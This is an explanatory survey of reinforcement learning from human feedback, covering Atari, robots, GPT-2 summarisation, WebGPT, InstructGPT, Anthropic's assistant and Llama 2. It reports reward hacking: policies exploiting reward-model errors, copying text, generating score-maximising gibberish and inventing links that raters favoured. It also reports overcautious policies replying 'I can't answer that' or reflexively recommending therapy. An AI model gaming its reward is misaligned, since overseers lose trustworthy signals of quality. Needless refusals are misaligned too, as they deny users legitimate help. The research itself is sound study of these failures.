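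In a video game this delay does little harm, since a behaviour that takes up 0.1% of play can hardly ruin the score. It matters much more if a household robot does something dangerous once in a thousand attempts. Leike and colleagues make the related point that feedback on a policy's own behaviour always comes after the fact. Someone can restart a simulation after a bad outcome, but some real-world outcomes are too harmful to allow even once.

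The Atari result also depended on who labelled the clips. In most runs, the labeller was a program with access to the score, so it could recognise any exploit that lost points within a clip. Human raters can't always do this. In Pong, they kept labelling new clips throughout training, but the learned reward still favoured easy hits because the raters had been choosing them. More labels from the same raters wouldn't have helped, as with the simulated hand's apparent grasp. The experiment therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that continued feedback removes exploits that are frequent, easy to observe and obvious to the rater.

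### Wrong answers and the choice of questions

Contractors in the human runs gave the wrong answer in 5 to 10% of comparisons. To measure the effect of such errors, Ibarz and colleagues added mistakes to the synthetic labels at various rates. Error rates similar to the contractors' had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where few comparisons are informative, so each wrong answer matters more. The experiment covered accidental mistakes, but not raters who consistently prefer the wrong behavior.

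The method chose clips for comparison at random. The team would have preferred to ask about the pairs on which the reward model was least certain, but using disagreement among several predictors to measure uncertainty worked no better than random choice and slowed down the updates. Christiano and colleagues, who used a different learning algorithm, had already found no reliable benefit from this approach. Both results count against this measure of uncertainty, though a better one might still help.

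### A programme for harder tasks

Leike and colleagues built a research programme on these experiments. Their approach, which they call *reward modelling*, separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. It assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They concede that the second assumption can fail for a yes-or-no question, where checking the answer may take as much work as finding it, but argue that it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation.

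They also give a short argument that a suitable reward exists. If the user would find at least one course of behaviour acceptable, then a reward given only for acceptable behaviour makes such behaviour the best strategy. The argument leaves out the hard part, which is whether a network can represent that reward, learn it from a practical number of labels and apply it correctly in new situations.

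Leike and colleagues name five obstacles to reward modeling: the amount of feedback needed, situations the feedback doesn't cover, reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes, and policies that don't pursue the reward even when it is correct. They divide reward hacking into gaming, where the policy exploits errors in the reward, and tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. A more accurate reward model helps against gaming, while preventing tampering requires secure software and hardware. They consider gaming "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

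Several of their proposals address what online feedback misses. Users could judge hypothetical situations before the policy reaches them, or a second system could search for exploits and show them to the user, though this would require many more labels. A separate model could block dangerous actions outright. They think blocking can work better than a large penalty, because a policy may still take a dangerous action if enough reward follows. They also note that the outputs of common neural networks continue in a straight line far from the training data, so the predicted reward can grow without limit on extreme inputs.

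The paper proposes *recursive reward modelling* for tasks that people can't judge unaided. Someone training a system to write a fantasy novel, for example, can't read a whole book for every comparison. Simpler systems, themselves trained on human feedback, could summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop. The user judges the novel with their help, and the system trained this way can then help to judge something harder. The paper lists as an open question whether small errors in the helpers would grow from one stage to the next, and warns that the whole programme might fail.

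### Robots after 2017

Demonstrations are often impractical to collect for robots. PEBBLE, a 2021 method, gets varied clips without them by training the policy to visit as wide a range of situations as possible before anyone compares clips. It also reuses old experience, rescoring all of it whenever the reward model changes. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared PEBBLE with an updated version of the 2017 method on two simulated walking tasks and two tasks for a simulated robot arm. PEBBLE did better in most cases, by a wide margin on the arm tasks.

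B-Pref's main purpose was to replace the perfect synthetic rater with more realistic ones. One simulated rater gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Another gives the most weight to the end of a clip. Each step counts 10% less than the one after it, so a step ten before the last has about a third of the last step's weight. Others declare ties or skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything useful. On the harder walking task, ties and skips worked better than always naming the clip with the higher true reward. A forced choice between two nearly equal clips may teach the model a distinction that hardly matters.

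Both methods often did badly when the rater gave wrong answers, though a similar error rate did little harm in most of the Atari games. The loss that Lee and colleagues describe does not account for random answers, which may explain part of the difference.

Reward hacking is easier to measure when researchers plant the flaw in the reward themselves. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) added flawed bonuses to the rewards of three simulated robots. A robot arm earned 50 extra points by holding its tip in a small region for 15 frames, and two running robots earned a bonus for movements that supposedly made a sensor malfunction. The standard algorithm learned to collect the bonuses at the expense of the task. The rewards were written by hand, so the experiment doesn't test a reward learned from human feedback.

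Their remedy starts by fitting a reward model to early experience that contains no exploits. For the robots, random movement was enough to provide this experience. When the reward for a new experience differs from the model's prediction, the method trains two copies of the policy, one with that experience and one without. It scores both copies using the current reward model and value estimates, which it holds fixed, and discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower. Over ten runs per task, the resulting policies performed about as well as policies trained on the true reward.

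The guarantee behind the method is simple. Suppose the estimated score $\hat J$ is always within $\epsilon$ of the true performance $J$, and write $\pi^+$ and $\pi^0$ for the copies with and without the new experience. If the method accepts the experience, then

$$J(\pi^+)\ \ge\ \hat J(\pi^+)-\epsilon\ \ge\ \hat J(\pi^0)-\epsilon\ \ge\ J(\pi^0)-2\epsilon,$$

so accepting it costs at most $2\epsilon$ in true performance compared with leaving it out. This requires the estimate to be accurate for both copies, including one that has just learned something new. The frozen reward model in Hero lacked exactly that accuracy. Opryshko and colleagues also gave their method an advantage that a physical robot wouldn't have, since in the main experiments it tried out both copies in the simulator itself before deciding what to learn.

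## From video clips to text, 2019 and 2020

The Atari and robot policies usually began by acting at random, but a language model trained on internet text already writes fluently. Feedback only has to change what it writes, though training that raises its score can also ruin its prose. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the 2017 method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the same method to train larger models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, two of the 2017 researchers, worked on both projects.

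### What changed

| | 2017: robots and Atari | 2020: summaries |
|---|---|---|
| What raters compare | Two clips of one or two seconds, usually from different situations | Two summaries of the same post |
| When the reward arrives | At every time step | Once, at the end of the summary |
| Starting policy | Untrained, acting at random | A language model trained to imitate human-written summaries |
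| Optimiser | TRPO for robots, A2C for Atari | PPO |
| Ensemble | Average of three reward predictors | One reward model, the best of 3 to 10 training runs |
| Timing of feedback | Throughout training | Large batches between training runs |
| Restraint on drift | A limit on each update for the robots, but none on total drift | A penalty for KL divergence from the starting policy |

Raters in the 2019 work chose the best of four texts, which made better use of the time they spent reading the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula extends easily to four texts. The probability of choosing one text is $e^{r}$ for that text divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ over all four. An earlier version asked raters to rate texts from 1 to 10, but their ratings drifted as they got used to the changing policy's output. Knox and Stone had suspected a similar drift in their trainers' feedback ten years earlier.

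In both projects the reward model started as a copy of a language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, so it didn't have to learn English from the comparisons. The policy writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token counts as an action, but the reward model only scores the finished text. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) handles this delay with a value function, which estimates the final score from an unfinished text. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value function its own network because sharing one with the policy could damage the policy's language ability early in training.

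PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, so both teams added a separate restraint.

### The penalty for drifting

The policies trained on the reward model's score minus a penalty:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the policy and $\rho$ is the reference model. If the policy and the reference model are equally likely to produce an answer, the penalty is zero. If the policy is ten times as likely to produce it, the penalty is $2.3\beta$. On average the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so $\beta$ is the number of points deducted from the score for each nat of divergence.

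The penalty keeps answers close to those the reward model saw in training and, as Stiennon and colleagues point out, also discourages the policy from producing only one kind of answer. In some of the 2019 tasks, raters judged only the style of a text, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The best policy under this reward has a simple form. For a single prompt, training tries to maximise

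$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}.$$

Now multiply each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and divide by the total, $Z$, so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\rho(y)}+\beta\ln Z$. When this replaces $r(y)$ in the first equation, $\rho$ cancels out:

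$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The sum in the second is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, uses this result to train a policy without a separate reward model.

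Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. A is dull, B is good, and C is garbled text that the reward model overrates.

| Answer | Score | Reference model | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| B | 1 | 39% | 57% | 38% |
| C | 3 | 1% | 11% | 54% |

With β = 1, C's weight is $0.01\times e^{3}$, or 0.20, out of a total of 1.86. With β = 0.5, it is $0.01\times e^{6}$, or 4.03, out of 7.52. The best policy is 0.27 nats from the reference model when β = 1 and 1.97 nats when β = 0.5.

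If the answers' true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, the reference model has an average true reward of 0.38. The best policy raises this to 0.46 with β = 1 but lowers it to −0.15 with β = 0.5. The average score meanwhile rises from 0.42 to 0.89 and then to 1.99. The penalty discourages rare answers whether they are good or bad, so it would hold back a rare and brilliant answer just as much as C.

Ziegler and colleagues compared trained policies with this optimum. In place of human raters, they used a classifier trained on Amazon reviews to score how positive each text was. After 2 million practice texts, PPO still fell well short of the best reward possible at a given KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. How far a policy drifts therefore depends on the length of training as well as on β.

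They also removed the penalty. The policy then responded to three different prompts with the same string of words, which included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated such text 99.97% likely to be positive. Adding a bonus for varied output only produced a different kind of gibberish.

### Style and summaries with GPT-2

In two of the four 2019 tasks, the policy continued a passage from a book. Raters chose the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β automatically during training to hold the KL divergence near 10 nats for the first task and 6 for the second.

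With 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred the trained policy to the starting model 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 comparisons made little difference, as did collecting comparisons throughout training instead of beforehand. For happiness, raters also preferred the policy trained on human choices to one trained on the Amazon classifier, which recognises favourable product reviews, 77% of the time.

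The other two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and summarising news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For these tasks, the team used 60,000 comparisons and kept collecting them during training. The table shows how often raters preferred the resulting policy to each alternative.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training on summaries | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
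| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Reddit users summarise their own posts, sometimes carelessly, which partly explains the Reddit result. One long post about a singer came with the summary "Emma music gud yes very love magic". But the policy also beat the human-written news summaries, and it lost to a program that copied the opening of the text.

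Online feedback, collected during training, seemed to help with summaries. The policy trained with it beat one trained on comparisons collected in advance 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news, although the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. Such results between training runs were noisy. On Reddit posts, the policy trained on 60,000 comparisons lost to one trained on 30,000 in 60% of cases.

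### Summaries that copied the text

The winning policy had mostly learned to copy. Ziegler and colleagues found that 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries, and 98% of those in its news summaries, were copied whole from the source. The copying was selective. About 28% of its Reddit summaries began with the post's first three words, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with a word such as "hello" or "okay". The starting model also skipped greetings, so the policy may not have learned this from the reward model.

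Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. The source supported every claim in 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries. For the model trained to imitate human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19, because it often swapped names or wrongly combined sentences.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) attributes the summarization models' copying to the instructions given to raters. Raters were told to reject summaries containing information that wasn't in the text, but had no instruction to penalize copying. The starting model sometimes copied, and because those summaries were accurate, training reinforced copying.

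Raters preferred the first three sentences of a post or article to a human-written summary 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters checked accuracy by looking for copied sentences, which is much faster than comparing a paraphrase with the source. They inferred this behavior from the raters' choices.

The raters' judgements of summaries differed from the researchers', so more comparisons from the same raters would have rewarded copying again. The researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices, but with the hired raters on only about 40%. Random answers would agree 25% of the time. The human evaluation couldn't expose the problem because it used the same pool of raters. Ziegler and colleagues call such an evaluation "perilous" for this reason.

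Online feedback also made it harder for the labelling company to catch careless raters before the reward model trained on their answers.

### A reversed sign

One change to the 2019 code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward in the sentiment task. This would normally produce gibberish, but the same error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the policy still stayed close to natural language. In effect it trained on

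$$-r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}.$$

By the earlier derivation, the best policy is then the reference model reweighted by $e^{-r/\beta}$. It produces fluent text, but most often the kind that raters liked least.

The instructions told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even when its tone was positive. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggest letting any rater stop a training run, much as workers at Toyota can stop a production line by pulling a cord.

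The policy produced offensive text even though the raters had recognised such text and the reward model had learned to score it low, so neither of the two gaps caused this failure. The KL penalty kept the text fluent, as it would for any goal.

### Closer work with raters

To remove the mismatch between raters and researchers, Stiennon and colleagues first switched to collecting comparisons in batches, as the 2019 paper had recommended. They collected a large batch, fitted a reward model to all the comparisons so far, trained a policy against it and sent samples of the policy's summaries to raters. Batches left time for quality control, but each policy trained against a frozen reward model, as in the Atari runs that failed. The KL penalty therefore had to limit how far the policy exploited the reward model's errors until the next batch.

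The researchers compared many summaries themselves before writing the instructions. New raters went through paid training, where they were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the team dismissed the weakest performers. Raters had to meet a minimum speed, but they were paid by the hour, so rushing did not earn them more.

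Before reading the original post, each rater also wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean. Someone who already knows what the post says can easily miss an ambiguity in its summary. After reading the post, the rater chose a summary and rated their confidence on a nine-point scale.

On a set of summaries from one model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Each choice was between two summaries, so random answers would agree half the time, and the figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019. But unlike in 2019, raters agreed with researchers at least as often as researchers agreed with one another. The remaining disagreement seems to reflect how hard the choices were. Discarding low-confidence answers, or all the answers from raters who agreed less often, didn't improve the reward model.

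The new summaries also contained less copied text. Measured by shared word pairs, the largest policy's summaries overlapped with the posts by 46% after training on human feedback, compared with 49% before. Better labelling may not be the only reason, because every 2020 policy first learned to imitate human-written summaries. In the 2019 work, a policy that started that way copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit, even with the original raters.

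### The main human evaluation

Raters compared the new policies' summaries with those that Reddit users had written for their own posts. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on human feedback 61% of the time. Summaries from a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries were preferred 43% of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained on human feedback did better still.

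The policies had also learned to write longer summaries, which cover more of the post. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, the larger policy's result fell by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the same model without human feedback. On a separate seven-point scale, raters gave the policy's summaries full marks 45% of the time, compared with 23% for those written by the posts' authors.

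The raters in this evaluation agreed with researchers 73% of the time, so the result is harder to attribute to a shortcut than the 2019 one. It still doesn't show that reinforcement learning was necessary. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours, and the team couldn't afford to have people spend the same time writing good summaries for a model to imitate. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the careful human work rather than from reinforcement learning.

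The policies also summarised news articles well without any training on them. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that, after adjusting for length, the larger policy scored higher than the human-written news summaries. Those summaries were easy to beat, because raters gave them an average of 5.54 out of 7, compared with 6.23 for the first three sentences of the article. They were bullet points from the news sites, and they often left out facts from the headline or added some that weren't in the article.

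### Training past the best summary

Stiennon and colleagues then tested how far they could trust the reward model. They trained a range of policies on an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter version, using different values of β. A β of 0.10 produced a policy 3.8 nats from the starting model, 0.07 gave 9.4 nats and 0.05 gave 19 nats. The most distant policy was 250 nats away. In a summary of about 50 tokens, a distance of 19 nats means that the chosen tokens are, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times as likely as under the starting model, while 250 nats makes them about 150 times as likely.

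For each policy, the team compared how often the reward model predicted that people would prefer the policy's summaries to the human-written ones with how often raters actually preferred them. Both rates rose with light training. With more training, the predicted rate kept rising while the actual rate fell, until higher scores went with worse summaries. Summaries have no game score to check the reward model against, so the researchers had to pay people to read them.

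The 250-nat policy's summaries show what kind of text the reward model scored highly. Its summary of a Reddit post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with a profane demand for change. Its summary of a post about a replacement worker who watched Netflix all day also contained "stubbornly postponees" and ended in "pls halp". The summary of a third post, by someone tired of questions about old scars, had the same ending.

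Stiennon and colleagues point out that these texts still give the rough gist of each post. The policy seems to have learned phrases that raised the score for almost any post and fitted a few details around them. Raters disliked the results, so this is an example of the modelling gap.

Tests of the final reward models found milder weaknesses of the same kind. The smaller model usually scored a summary higher after the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end, even when the post told an embarrassing story and didn't ask for advice. Most of the training posts came from relationship forums, where people often ask for advice. A similar bias in the earlier model may explain the pleas for help. The larger model did much better on this test, but it was worse than the smaller one at marking down a summary that just repeated the post's title. It also favoured longer summaries. When people had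 improved a summary by shortening it, the model chose the improved version about two-thirds of the time, while human judges chose it 76% of the time.

ROUGE, a hand-written measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, performed worse than the learned reward models. Stiennon and colleagues generated up to 2,048 summaries per post and kept the one that ROUGE or a reward model scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, the quality of the summaries selected by ROUGE peaked earlier and at a much lower level. Best-of-n sampling and PPO gave summaries of similar quality at the same average score, but PPO had moved further from the starting model. A given KL divergence from that model therefore doesn't imply the same amount of over-optimisation under both methods. Later experiments measured this difference with fitted curves.

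The final reward models trained on more data than the one in the test, including over 8,000 comparisons between summaries from the policies at 9.4 and 19 nats. Those policies had been trained on the earlier reward model, so the new models could learn from its mistakes. The final policies were 18 nats from their starting point for the smaller model and 14 for the larger.

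## Assistants trained on human comparisons, 2021 to 2023

Between 2021 and 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta trained general assistants on human comparisons. They kept most of the method from the summary experiments, including PPO and the penalty for KL divergence, but used the reward model to score far more kinds of text, such as stories, explanations of code and answers to questions on any subject. Raters could check a summary against the original post, but they often knew little about the subject of an assistant's answer.

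### Answering questions with a browser

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, still worked on a single task, but it was answering open-ended questions on any topic. They trained versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with up to 175 billion parameters, to use a text-only web browser. The policy could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages, and then wrote an answer based on its quotations. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. People recorded about 6,000 demonstrations for the policy to imitate and made about 21,500 comparisons between answers.

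The researchers used the resulting reward model for best-of-n sampling and for reinforcement learning with PPO. In best-of-n sampling, the imitation policy wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked one. Raters preferred that answer to a single answer from the same policy 68% of the time. They preferred the PPO policy's answers to the imitation policy's 58% of the time. Combining the two methods was hardly better than best-of-n sampling alone.

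Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-64 sampling did better than PPO. Sixty-four attempts let the policy visit many more websites, and the reward model could judge what it had found with hindsight. Reinforcement learning needs careful tuning and makes a policy's answers less varied, so sampling more of them helps less. The reward model had trained mainly on answers from imitation and best-of-n sampling, which may have made it easier for PPO to exploit. Best-of-n also had the advantage of using 64 times as much computing on every question. Careful tuning of the imitation policy closed much of its initial gap with the PPO policy.

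### InstructGPT's three stages

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for, producing models they called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' answers, mostly to prompts that customers had typed into a web page for trying out earlier versions.

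| Stage | Training prompts from raters | Training prompts from customers | What raters provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

GPT-3 first learned to imitate the example answers. A version with 6 billion parameters then served as the reward model for policies of every size, because training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable. Finally, PPO trained the imitation policy to raise the reward model's score, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the original imitation policy.

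Each ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The loss averages over all of them:

$$\text{loss}=-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}}$$

Here $r_w$ is the score of the answer the rater preferred, and $r_l$ is the score of the other. Suppose a rater ranks four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the model scores them 2, 1, 1 and 0. Four of the six pairs have a gap of one point and a loss of 0.31 each. A and D have a gap of two points and a loss of 0.13. B and C have equal scores and a loss of 0.69, the largest of the six. The average loss is 0.35.

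Pairs from the same ranking share many answers. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, each answer could contribute to as many as eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They therefore trained on all the pairs from each ranking together, which also reduced computation because the network had to process each answer only once.

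### Limiting the loss of other abilities

Training on customers' prompts made the policy worse at some things GPT-3 could already do, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", and they worried that developers would avoid safer training if it cost them performance. Their remedy was to keep training on some of GPT-3's original internet text during reinforcement learning:

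$$\text{objective}=\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\pi(z)\right]$$

Here $R(x,y)$ is the score minus the KL penalty, as in the summary experiments. In the second term, $z$ is a piece of the original text, and the term rises when the policy assigns that text a higher probability. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the weight of this term.

The KL penalty is not an easy substitute for mixing in pretraining text, because it measures drift only on answers to the training prompts. Raising the penalty's coefficient lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored reading comprehension. Mixing in pretraining text reduced the drop in scores on every test, though InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Pretraining text can also contain behaviour that the raters were trying to remove, and mixing it in makes the policy more likely to reproduce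 that behaviour.

### The main comparison

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time (±3 points). When the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt with examples, raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT policy with PPO took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

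Some of this improvement came before any reinforcement learning, since a model trained only by imitation beat GPT-3 with its introductory prompt. The test prompts might have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for earlier versions of it, but the results changed little on prompts written for GPT-3.

Most of the judges had also supplied the training comparisons, so Ouyang and colleagues hired new raters from the same companies to test whether the policy had just learned the original raters' personal tastes. The new raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. In a related test, reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by raters whose comparisons they had been trained on, and 70% of those made by other raters. The reward models had therefore learned something the raters had in common, which could include mistakes.

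### Reward and the square root of KL

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained assistants of up to 52 billion parameters. Raters held written conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply, and in others they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful one. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not first train the policy on answers written by raters.

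"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2022) reports that, for much of training, the reward model's score rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Doubling the gain in score therefore required about four times the divergence.

This is plausible because a small change to the policy changes its average reward in proportion to the size of the change, since the policy has not yet been tuned for that reward. KL divergence is at its minimum at the starting point, so it grows with the square of the change. For example, if a policy answers yes half the time and the reward is 1 for yes and 0 for no, raising yes to 60% adds 0.1 to the average reward, at a divergence of 0.020 nats. Raising it to 70% instead adds 0.2, at 0.082 nats.

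Bai and colleagues take the straight line as a sign that most of the training makes small adjustments to what the model could already do, though they call some of their ideas about it conjecture. The lines for policies of different sizes were roughly parallel, so training a small policy might help predict how training a large one will go. The relation is based on the reward model's score, not people's own judgements.

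The penalty for drifting from the initial model barely restrained these policies. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so it usually subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. The team thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

### Checking one reward model with another

Having people evaluate a policy throughout training is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues devised a cheaper check. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained the policy against the first model and used the second only to score the results. The two models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, and the gap widened.

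The team also tested seven sizes of reward model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found the larger ones harder to exploit. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored badly on the largest one.

A simplified formula shows which errors the split test can find. Write the two scores as

$$s_1=q+b+e_1,\qquad s_2=q+b+e_2,$$

where $q$ is the answer's real quality, $b$ is an error that both models make, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are errors peculiar to each. Training against the first model pushes up $s_1$, which the policy can achieve by raising $q$, $b$ or $e_1$. The gap between the models is $s_1-s_2=e_1-e_2$. It exposes a policy that exploits $e_1$, but $b$ cancels out.

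The shared error can be large, because both halves of the data come from the same raters, who followed the same instructions and judged answers from the same models. For example, Anthropic's raters often preferred replies that contained web links, even when the links didn't work. Both halves contain that preference, so a policy that invents links can raise both scores. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that such correlated failures make the test inconclusive.

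A split test therefore detects part of the modelling gap and none of the judgement gap. The second score may still be rising when the gap between the scores widens, only more slowly than the first, so a widening gap does not prove that the answers are getting worse. Raters who compared policies from different stages of training saw clear improvement, though not by the amounts the reward model predicted.

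Nakano and colleagues also trained a second reward model on separate comparisons. It predicted human preferences well for best-of-n sampling, but they recommended it only for policies that hadn't been trained with reinforcement learning, even though a dependable check is most useful for policies that have.

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta checked the reward models for its assistant, Llama 2-Chat, against a more general one trained on public collections of comparisons. Different raters had produced those collections, so the check might have revealed some habits peculiar to Meta's raters. Meta saw no divergence, but its own reward models had also trained partly on public comparisons, so they weren't fully independent of the general one.

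Llama 2-Chat's results against ChatGPT also depended on the judge. Meta's reward models scored it above ChatGPT from the third round of training. Its lead was smaller when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the judge, though the latest version still had a win rate above 60%. Human raters, on a different set of prompts, preferred the largest version 36% of the time and ChatGPT 32.5% of the time, and called the rest ties.

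### Fresh comparisons every week

Bai and colleagues thought their reward model was unreliable at high scores because they had few comparisons between very good replies. So roughly once a week for about five weeks, they had raters compare replies from their best policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models on all of them, and trained new policies against those reward models. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's replies more alike, so they kept several versions in use at once to preserve some variety.

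The new comparisons, in which raters were choosing between two good replies, were harder to predict. The final reward model predicted the rater's choice 74% of the time for replies from the original model, 70% for replies chosen by best-of-n sampling and 67% for replies from the weekly policies.

Raters clearly preferred the policies trained this way, but these policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment on helpfulness. They trained one policy using 44,000 comparisons from the original model, and another using the same number split equally between the original model, best-of-n sampling and the weekly policies. Raters preferred the second, which shows that comparisons between better replies improve training more than the same number between weaker ones. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of weekly renewal,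 since a third of the second dataset came from best-of-n sampling.

Meta used the same approach on a larger scale. It collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat. Before each new round, it collected comparisons of answers from the latest models. Up to the fourth version, Meta trained the policy to imitate whichever of several sampled answers the reward model scored highest. Later it added PPO.

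The third version of Meta's model was trained only on answers from the second, and it became worse at writing rhymes. Meta solved this by adding the best answers from all earlier rounds back to the training data. A reward model that is kept close to the latest policy does not reveal when the policy loses a skill that the current comparisons seldom test.

### One score for many tasks

InstructGPT's reward model had to score responses to whatever customers asked for, not just summaries as the summarisation reward model did. About 46% of customers' prompts asked for new text such as a story, 12% were open questions, 11% asked for ideas and only 4% asked for a summary. Raters had to guess from the prompt what the customer wanted, without seeing where the answer would appear.

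Some of these aims can conflict. When a user asks for help with something harmful, for example, refusing is safe but not helpful. OpenAI told raters to prioritize helpfulness when comparing responses for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned a different standard from the one the researchers wanted the policy to meet.

Bai and colleagues measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting which reply was less harmful, and the reverse was also true. Large models learned both from mixed data more easily than small ones.

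Even with mixed data, early policies learned to recommend therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed even slight displeasure. The raters who tried to provoke harm had always chosen the worse reply, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. Policies could therefore easily score high by replying "I can't answer that." The team partly corrected this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and recommended that others collect comparisons in which raters choose the best reply.

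Meta trained two reward models instead, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Rather than add the scores together, it switched between them:

$$R=\begin{cases}R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is marked as risky or } R_{\text{safety}}<0.15\\ R_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under this rule, being useful can't make up for an answer looking unsafe. On Meta's safety test, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. The rule covered the other 45% only if Meta had marked the prompt as risky.

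### Raters who disagree

InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while Anthropic's researchers and raters agreed only about 63% of the time. The Anthropic team, Bai and colleagues, chose to let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected them for lively, well-written conversations rather than for agreeing with the researchers. They hoped that a large and varied dataset would make up for less careful checking.

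Some evidence supports that hope. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, even though it had learned only from the raters. A reward model can average out individual raters' mistakes, as a vote can, but not the mistakes that most raters share.

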